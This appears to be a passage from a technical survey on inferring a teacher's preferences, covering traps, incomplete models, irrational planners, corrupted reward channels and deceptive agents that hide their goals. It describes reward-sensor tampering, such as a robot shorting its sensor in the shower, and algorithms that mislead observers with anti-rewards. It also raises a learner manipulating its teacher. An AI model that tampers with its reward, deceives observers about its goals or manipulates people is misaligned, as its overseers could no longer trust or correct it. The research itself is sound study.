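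Traps also make planning harder for a learner without a teacher. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, notes that when traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for the learner's beliefs is NP-hard, and this holds with only a few hypotheses, all deterministic. The delegating learner avoids this calculation because it plans for one hypothesis at a time and relies on the teacher for safety.

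### Never means never

The first condition doesn't allow even a tiny chance of disaster. Suppose the teacher presses the trap once in a billion steps and every hypothesis allows for this. All three buttons then pass the learner's check. The learner picks its first button according to a randomly drawn hypothesis, so it presses the trap on its first step with probability one third.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which excludes such a teacher, but no real person is known to satisfy the condition. Kosoy concedes that the condition is unrealistic for humans. She adds that it assumes the teacher can already avoid every catastrophe, so it rules out the use she cares about most, which is for an AI system to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent by themselves. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a variant in which the learner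 can mitigate catastrophes that the teacher couldn't, but the 2019 paper itself leaves that variant out.

### Small mistakes that add up

Kosoy expected the theorem to extend well beyond finite Markov decision processes, but she also built an environment where a merely sane teacher isn't enough. The player has three actions, and the environment counts how often the player takes $a$ and $b$ until the player commits by taking $c$. The player receives rewards only after committing. If the player commits after 100 steps, each of the next 100 steps gives a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the right action's share of the count, and later steps give none.

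There are two possible universes. The right action is $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second, and they are otherwise identical.

| Actions before committing | Expected reward in the first universe | Expected reward in the second universe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times $a$ | 100 | 0 |
| 50 times each | 50 | 50 |
| 100 times $b$ | 0 | 100 |

The teacher knows which universe she is in, but she chooses between $a$ and $b$ by coin toss until it is time to commit. Half her choices are wrong, and each wrong choice lowers her expected reward by 1, the same as wasting a single step. She therefore meets a natural version of the sanity condition for environments with a memory, in which actions become rarer the more reward they lose, but small losses are allowed. Yet her small losses add up to half the reward she could have earned.

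The teacher's coin tosses look the same in both universes, and no reward arrives before she commits, so the learner finds out nothing by delegating to her. It also finds out nothing by experimenting with $a$ and $b$. After someone commits, the rewards soon show which action is right, but nobody can change the count. However the learner divides its 100 steps, it earns at most 50 in at least one universe.

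A longer horizon doesn't help, because the stakes grow with it. With a discounted horizon of $t$ steps, a player who knows the universe does best by committing after about $0.69\,t$ steps, which earns 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. The example with 100 steps corresponds to a horizon of about 144. An even mix earns 0.125, whether the horizon is a thousand steps or a billion.

Kosoy writes that the teacher behaves identically in both universes until somebody commits. This is slightly too strong, because the best moment to commit depends on the count. If the learner has taken only $a$, a teacher in the first universe is ready to commit at step $0.69\,t$ and a teacher in the second isn't, so delegating then would reveal the universe. But a short calculation shows that neither teacher would commit before step $0.69\,t$, whatever the count. By then the learner has made $0.69\,t$ choices without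 any information, and in at least one universe no more than half of them were right. Even if it knew from that step on which universe it was in, it could earn only about 0.15 there instead of 0.25.

The theorem for finite environments still holds. With a fixed number of states, the counter must stop at some maximum, say 100, and the 50 rewards at stake become negligible as the horizon grows to a million. Kosoy's counter keeps growing with the horizon, so a bad count can lose a fixed fraction of $t$, and $\tau/t$ in the bound never shrinks.

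### A faster computer wouldn't help

In the cryptographic game, the learner had enough data but too little time to decode it. Here, the two universes produce the same data until it is too late to use the difference, so even unlimited computing power would not help. Switching control undetected defeated the harsher version of the cryptographic game, but it does not help here because the environment contains no opponent and treats the learner and the teacher alike.

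A learner that sees rewards can do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can always ignore them. Since even that learner can't do well in both universes, a learner that has to infer the reward from the same teacher can't either.

The obvious fix is a more careful teacher. In this environment, one wrong choice loses about $0.36/t$ on the scale from 0 to 1. A teacher who satisfies the stronger condition with $\beta = t$ therefore takes the wrong action at most 70% as often as the right one, and a couple of hundred delegations would almost certainly show which action she prefers. Kosoy considered a condition that rules out small losses in the distant future, but worried that it might be too stringent. Under that condition, a person saving for retirement would have to get most of her daily choices right, even though she won't see their effects for decades.

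Another option is to restrict the class of environments. Kosoy thought her theory could cover finite environments with hidden states, and some infinite ones under further mathematical assumptions. Any such class has to exclude cases where the stakes build up unseen over the whole horizon. This is a significant limitation because some ordinary decisions are a bit like this, as when a student may spend years choosing courses before finding out which ones mattered.

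### Letting an opponent fill the gaps

Kosoy put most hope in a third repair, incomplete models. Unlike an ordinary hypothesis, which gives a probability for everything that might happen, an incomplete model gives only some of these probabilities and leaves the rest to an imagined adversary. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she describes such a model as a set of probability distributions. The learner chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that the adversary will pick the worst distribution in the set.

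Suppose a driver knows only that the motorway is clear between 40% and 70% of the time. A clear motorway is worth 10 to him, a jammed one 0, and the side road always 5. The motorway guarantees him an average of only 4, so he takes the side road.

In the commitment example, an incomplete model could leave open whether $a$ or $b$ is the right action. The best reward the learner can guarantee is then 50, by playing each action with equal probability. A learner that earns 50 has no regret, because regret is now measured against what the model guarantees rather than the 100 that an informed player would get. The incomplete model gives the learner no new information, but it lowers the benchmark to a reward the learner can achieve with the information it has.

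Kosoy suggested in 2017 that the incomplete counterpart of a Markov decision process might be a stochastic game, where an arbitrary opponent also influences what happens next. She first worked out a simpler case in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from a set that the learner doesn't know. Her regret bounds compare the learner's reward with the value of this game, the most that a player who knew the sets could guarantee.

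Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to stochastic games played in episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, their learner's total regret over $T$ episodes grows at most as

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\, T},$$

ignoring logarithms, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. They measure regret against the guaranteed value because an earlier result had shown that competing with the best choice in hindsight can require regret exponential in the length of an episode. But the game starts afresh after every episode, so no mistake is permanent. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$.

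Two papers from 2026 bring the idea closer to a working implementation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof-of-concept agent for decision problems without states. In an environment with uncertainty of this kind, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents.

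Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case that a learner can handle in polynomial time. In each round, the learner chooses a point, sees an outcome, and receives a reward that is a known linear function of both. Unknown linear equations relate the point to the average outcome, and the opponent may draw the outcome from any distribution whose average satisfies them.

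A simple version of Kosoy and Pathak's learner repeats each choice $n$ times and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid of the choice-outcome pairs it treats as possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid whenever a new average falls outside. In the algorithm of Amin and colleagues, the ellipsoid instead shrank with every mistake. The learner doesn't need to discover what the opponent could do but never does. With $n$ near $T^{2/3}$, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{2/3}$, and a refined version achieves $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. But Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, and they call their result a small step.

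In each of these papers, the learner faces an opponent but has no teacher to delegate to and no reward function to infer. The results also don't cover traps with permanent effects, because the problems either have no states or restart after every episode.

Kosoy's theorem requires each hypothesis to give the exact probability of everything the teacher might do, which is a lot to know about a person. Combining incomplete models with delegation would remove this requirement. The sanity condition is an incomplete description of the teacher, because it specifies only what she never does and what she does at least occasionally. A learner that could work from this description alone wouldn't need an exact model of her, but it would still need to see the reward. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* turns to a different protocol for learning what people value, "Physicalist Superimitation", which Kosoy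 describes as hypothetical.

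## What if the teacher is irrational, manipulated or hiding its goals?

A merely sane teacher may waste most of her time, but she never takes a ruinous action. Every positive result so far has relied on an assumption like this about how the teacher's behaviour relates to her reward. Such an assumption can fail because she plans badly, because something distorts what the learner sees, or because she wants to hide her goal from the learner.

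### One policy, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong split a teacher into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner, which contains all the teacher's skill, habits and biases, turns a reward function into a policy. The learner sees the policy $\pi$, but not $R$ or $p$, and has to find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. To isolate this problem, they assume the learner knows both the policy and the environment perfectly.

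In the house with a study and a kitchen, the teacher walks to the kitchen and stays there. Several pairs explain this:

- She prefers the kitchen and plans perfectly.
- She prefers the study and always picks the plan that is worst for her.
- She goes to the kitchen whatever she prefers.

Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the same policy. A perfect teacher's walk to the kitchen at least showed that the kitchen's reward was no lower than the study's, but we can't infer even that without an assumption about the planner.

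With a perfect teacher, new environments removed most of the ambiguity. They don't help here. Write $-p$ for the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

and this holds in every environment. A rational teacher and her reversed twin, who wants the opposite and always fails to get it, never behave differently. The indifferent planner can also match any behaviour in any number of environments.

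A wage can distinguish a rational teacher from her reversed twin, who acts against her own preferences, only if both want the money and the twin acts against that preference too. If the rational teacher prefers the kitchen by 20 per step, she takes a job in the study that pays 30. Her twin prefers the study by 20 even without the wage, so the job makes the study better for her by 50, and she goes to the kitchen. But if the twin acted against her preferences about rooms and not about money, she would accept and refuse exactly the same jobs as the rational teacher.

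### Do simple explanations win?

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They argue that preferring the simplest pair still doesn't let the learner identify the teacher's true reward function.

A short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent planner, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The same is true of a greedy teacher who looks one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does. Reversing the true pair also adds little complexity, because it takes only two minus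 signs.

Mindermann and Armstrong then argue that the explanation people would accept is longer than these absurd ones, because it has to specify how biased the teacher is and about what. Ariely and colleagues found that an irrelevant number, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of a shopper would have to include the size of the bias for each. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so the policy alone doesn't determine which explanation is right. Mindermann and Armstrong present their claim about length as a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

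We can test the argument on a simple teacher who lives in a maze of 10,000 squares and always takes the shortest path to square *x*. Listing one of four moves for every square takes 20,000 bits. "Maximise a reward that is 1 at *x*" takes far fewer. The indifferent explanation can be almost as short, because it can describe her as following, for no reason, the policy that would maximise a reward at *x*. This adds only a few instructions. For this teacher, the sensible explanation is therefore only slightly simpler than the indifferent one, whereas for a human, according to the conjecture, it would be more complex.

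A small lead can matter a lot, because simplicity priors usually halve an explanation's weight for every extra bit. A difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem bounds the difference in length only by some constant, which leaves room for odds like these in either direction. The constant depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. We would need to know the true pair already to choose a language that expresses it as a single symbol.

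Simplicity has the most trouble ruling out the reversed twin, a model in which a person has the opposite goals and acts to defeat them. A program that finds the largest number in a list is the same length as one that finds the smallest, so simplicity gives no obvious reason to think that people try to get what they want rather than avoid it.

New environments rule out only the greedy explanation, not the other two, and only if the learner keeps the reward for each square and move fixed across environments. When the walls shift, the teacher's best move from a square may change, and a reward for the old move then predicts the wrong one.

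### What a modest assumption can do

Mindermann and Armstrong think the problem may still be solvable, because people often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

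If the teacher touches a hot pan and pulls her hand back, we assume that the burn was unpleasant and that she reacted sensibly. This assumption rules out a planner that always acts against the teacher's preferences. To rule out one that acts sensibly around hot pans but against her preferences when choosing rooms, the learner also has to assume that competence in one kind of choice carries over to another. That isn't strictly true of anybody, but it is true enough to make it very unlikely that the teacher wants the opposite of what her choices suggest.

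A limit on the teacher's losses, which Kim and colleagues assume for their imperfect demonstrators, has a similar effect. The learner excludes any reward function under which her behaviour would lose more than the limit, including a reversed version of the true one if it expresses a strong preference. But if she actually loses more than the limit, the learner also excludes her true reward function, and no further demonstrations can bring it back.

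### A slightly wrong model of the teacher

In practice, researchers assume a specific planner, so it matters how much error in that assumption the learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) summarise their analysis of the three standard choices in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. They ask whether a learner with a wrong model of the teacher still infers a reward function that gives the right optimal policies, or the right ranking of all policies.

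The assumption that the teacher is optimal is highly sensitive to error. Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that she is exponentially more likely to choose better options (as with the poacher who chose between hunting sites), tolerates at least moderate errors. The maximum causal entropy model, which assumes that she trades reward against randomness, falls between the two in sensitivity.

Some errors in the learner's model of the teacher are harmless. If one action is worth 1 more than another and the sharpness of the teacher's choices is 2, she picks the better action 88% of the time. A learner that assumes a sharpness of 1 will infer a difference of 2 instead. This doubles every reward without changing how the actions rank, though the scale would matter in a task with a known wage.

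But none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, and a small example shows how much damage this can do. By trying different prices, the learner finds that the teacher will pay exactly 1 now for an outcome that arrives 300 steps later. Her discount factor is 0.99, so the outcome is worth

$$\frac{1}{0.99^{300}} \approx 20$$

to her. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and calculates $1/0.98^{300} \approx 429$. An error of one hundredth has made the estimate 21 times too high. If a later task offers the same outcome immediately for 100, the learner buys it, and she loses about 80.

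More offers with the same delay wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a different delay would. If the same outcome came after 100 steps, the learner would predict that she pays 57, but she would pay about 7.5. Skalse and Abate count any difference in the optimal policies or the ranking as a failure, so their results don't measure the size of such errors. They suggest measuring the distance between the true and inferred rewards as a next step.

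A model can also have the wrong form, as in an example from Steinhardt and Evans. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. The work costs her 1, and finishing earns a reward that shrinks slightly each day. If she were fully rational, she would do the task on the first day or never, but she waits until the last day. Her behaviour makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. If work today costs 1 and work tomorrow feels like it costs 0.5, waiting looks better every day until the deadline.

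Steinhardt and Evans simulated two learners. One assumed that Alice acted optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it was very confident that the reward was worth less to her than the effort of the work. When she finished on the ninth day, it attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care about the reward.

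Checking predictions doesn't reliably catch errors like the first learner's. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal but gets a few details wrong may score lower.

Modelling each demonstrator's noise separately doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues study two standard approaches, one that gives every demonstrator a noise level and one that learns from a ranking of demonstrators. They construct cases where both keep a fixed error, while the guaranteed error of their own method can be made as small as they like. One reason is that maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign a high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often.

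This failure goes away if we assume that the learner's set of possible planners includes the teacher's real one, with the right discount factor and the right account of what the teacher knows. For example, someone may walk to a closed café because she doesn't know it has closed, and a learner that assumes she does know will infer that she likes walking.

### When the evidence is corrupt

Even a rational teacher is no help if the learner receives a distorted record of what she wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a true reward $\dot R(s)$ for each state and a corruption function $C_s$ that determines what the learner observes there:

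$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward. Another is a learner that systematically misreads its supervisor's behavior in a certain state as a sign that she wants to stay there. Neither error requires tampering, though the model covers tampering too.

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no learner is guaranteed to do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. In the house, a sensor that reads 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the study may be accurate, or it may be swapping the two rewards. The learner can't tell which, so it loses at least half the reward in one of the two cases. The proof pairs every possible world with one where the rewards are reversed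 but the readings are the same.

Mindermann and Armstrong apply this theorem to irrational teachers. If the teacher's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, a learner that acts on its best guess may have at least half the largest possible regret.

Limiting the corruption isn't enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues describe a class of environments without traps, where the learner can stay in any state, most states have a decent reward, and at most two are corrupt. A Bayesian learner that knows all this and tries to infer the true reward can still lose $1 - 1/n$ per step on average, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The learner settles on the state whose reading looks best, and that reading may be false. Revisiting the state doesn't help, because the only evidence about it comes from the state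 itself, and the reading is the same every time.

Everitt and colleagues also find that choosing at random among the states that look good can limit the damage when those states far outnumber the corrupt ones. If 100 states look good and at most five of them are corrupt, a random choice picks a corrupt one at most 5% of the time. A learner that always picks the state with the highest observed reward may pick a corrupt one every time.

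### Several independent witnesses

A learner that watches a teacher can get evidence about the reward in places neither of them is in. If the teacher is in the hall and turns towards the kitchen instead of another room, the learner finds out something about the reward in both rooms. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, and it lets the learner check one source of evidence against another.

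They illustrate it with two states, which could be our two rooms. The learner knows that its sensors fail in at most one room. In both rooms, its sensors indicate that the kitchen is worth 1 and the study 0. These values must be right, because otherwise the sensors would be failing in both rooms. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets a reading for each room only while it is in that room. Three possibilities then remain: both readings are correct, the kitchen is really worth 0, or the study is really worth 1.

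In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the learner can find the true reward of any state that it can observe either from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case it takes a majority vote. With two corrupt states, five witnesses are enough, because at least three of them agree on the truth. If every state meets this condition and the learner can always get from any state to any other, it finds the whole reward function in finite expected time. The bound on this time is

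$$4D\,A^{2D}\,S^3,$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $D$ the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. With ten states, four actions and $D = 5$, that is about 21 billion steps. The proof uses a learner that wanders at random, and a sensible one should need far fewer.

Learning from an observed teacher is safer than learning from a reward sensor, but Everitt and colleagues consider stories and occasional careful human evaluations of a situation safer still. The teacher's actions give the learner information only about situations she can reach from her current one, whereas a story can describe any situation and can reach the learner in almost any other. The learner therefore has more sources of evidence about each situation.

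A vote corrects errors that depend on where the learner is, but not errors the teacher makes herself, because five working cameras will all record the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that irrational teachers probably call for different assumptions. Manipulation causes the same difficulty. If a salesman persuades the teacher that she needs another freezer when she doesn't, all later evidence will indicate that she wants one.

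The learner itself may manipulate the teacher. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that an agent manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where her policy is very bad by her own reward function. But a learner can apply this test only if it has correctly separated her reward from her planner. Under the indifferent explanation, nothing she does is a mistake, so no amount of pressure would count as manipulation.

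Corruption can be removed if every part of the reward shows up in some trusted source, or in enough sources that the corrupt ones are always outnumbered. For a manipulated teacher, those sources have to be ones the manipulator can't influence, such as records of how the teacher behaved before the manipulation began. Kosoy's delegation theorem instead requires the teacher to avoid corruption in advance.

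### Teachers who hide what they want

In the earlier game between a ranger and a poacher, the ranger learned from the poacher's choices, but the poacher can also learn from the ranger's. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, point out that poachers can use patrol routes to find the animals. The ranger is then the teacher, and has good reason to hide its goals.

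Some of the work on hiding comes from radar, where a target may want to find out what an enemy radar is trying to achieve. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats such an observer as an economist watching a shopper. In round $k$, the observer sets the prices $\alpha_k$, and the shopper spends a fixed budget on a basket $\beta_k$. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, says that the purchases fit some utility function (the economist's word for a reward function) exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ with

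$$\phi_s \le \phi_k + \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k) \quad \text{for all } s, k.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of basket $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the value of a little more money in that round.

For example, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2 on Monday, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two pears. On either day, the other day's basket would have cost only 8. The inequalities then require $\phi_2 \le \phi_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $\phi_1 \le \phi_2 - 2\lambda_2$, so each basket would have to be better than the other, and no utility function fits. The theorem assumes that more of everything is better, which is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe, and this assumption excludes the reversed twin.

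An agent that knows about the test can choose its responses to spoil it. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) do this for a radar whose observer already knows its utility function and is trying to work out its budget instead. The radar departs from its budget just enough that its true budget passes the observer's test by a much smaller margin. A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the margin disappears.

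Pattanayak and colleagues simulated 100 rounds in which the radar divided its power among six waveforms, with $\eta$ between 0.05 and 0.95. Stronger masking required larger departures from the budget, but they report that even small departures made the observer's estimate much less accurate. As long as $\eta$ is below 1, the true budget still passes the test, so an observer that keeps every budget consistent with the data will keep the true one. The masking works against an observer that trusts the best-fitting candidate. They also assume the observer doesn't know about the masking, and leave the case where it does to future work.

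### Noise doesn't hide much

Chirra and colleagues prove that an agent cannot hide its preferences from a common type of observer by behaving more randomly. They consider an agent that acts as randomly as it can while still earning some minimum reward under its reward function $R$. Its policy maximises $\lambda R$ plus a bonus for randomness, for some positive number $\lambda$. An observer that uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes behaviour of exactly this form, so it recovers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as $R$. This holds however low the minimum is, as long as it is above what completely random behaviour would earn.

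Suppose the ranger patrols the north 90% of the time because it has more animals. In a simple choice between two sites, the poacher estimates the north's advantage as $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. If the ranger patrols the north only 60% of the time, the estimate drops to 0.4 but still favors the north. At 51%, the poacher needs roughly 10,000 observations to be fairly sure which site the ranger prefers, so noise only delays the discovery.

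Chirra and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent deceive the observer. Their algorithm adds an "anti-reward" that draws the agent towards worse routes, so that the observer mistakes them for the valuable ones. It also guarantees the agent a minimum of real reward. They report that the algorithm hid the reward better than earlier methods on several benchmarks, including against two observers designed to account for deception.

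Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, distinguish three aims a deceptive agent may have. It may want the observer to draw any wrong conclusion, to draw a particular wrong conclusion, or to consider a true and a false goal equally likely. They tested each aim in a simulated network defence problem, against Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and two based on maximum entropy. These algorithms work from the totals of the features they observe, so the agent misleads them by changing how often it visits each state. The deception succeeded in every case, and the agent kept at least 98% of the reward it could have earned honestly.

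### What hiding costs

A teacher who will give up only 2% of her reward is limited in what she can hide. If her favourite room is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, she can hide which is which only by behaving the same way in both cases. She then loses at least half her reward in one of them, by the same mirror argument used for the learner with the unreliable sensor. A teacher who keeps at least 98% of her reward spends at least 98% of her time in her favourite room, so anyone who knows she keeps that much can tell which room it is.

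A teacher can hide her goal with little loss of reward when another option is almost as good. If the kitchen is worth 1, the garden 0.98 and the study 0, she can live in the garden and lose only 2%. An observer that assumes she is optimal wrongly concludes that the kitchen is no better than the garden and may be worthless. An observer that allows for a loss of up to 2% can't tell how good the kitchen is, but it avoids false conclusions because it keeps her true reward function among the possibilities.

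The learner can therefore avoid this failure if it knows a limit on how much the teacher will sacrifice to mislead it, and can watch her when more than that is at stake. For example, if somebody locks the garden, she has to choose between the kitchen and the study, and she would have to give up everything to hide her preference. If there is no limit on what she will sacrifice, she can hide anything that shows only in her behaviour.

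Some unhelpful teachers give only correct examples but choose ones that teach little. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested such a teacher on several tasks, including inverse reinforcement learning on a grid of 64 squares with a random reward in each. In every round, the teacher received a random batch of 20 correct examples, each consisting of a square and the move to make there, and showed the learner the least useful one. Over 20 random seeds, a learner that took the examples at face value barely improved, while a learner that knew how the teacher selected them still learned effectively.

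The successful learner also sees the examples the teacher passed over. If the teacher is helpful, the learner compares the chosen example with the rest of the batch and shifts its estimate further towards whatever makes that example the most useful choice. It reverses the sign of this correction if the teacher is hostile. A hostile teacher can't stall the learner by repeating one example forever, as the opponent who picked the tasks could, because each batch is new.

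This learner knew from the start which kind of teacher it had. When Yuan and colleagues instead paired a learner that expected help with a teacher that chose at random, modelling the teacher brought no benefit, probably because the learner read meaning into choices that had none. In a version with 25 coloured squares and human teachers who were trying to help, the learner that expected help did significantly better than one that didn't. It still did worse than it had with a teacher programmed to behave exactly as it expected.
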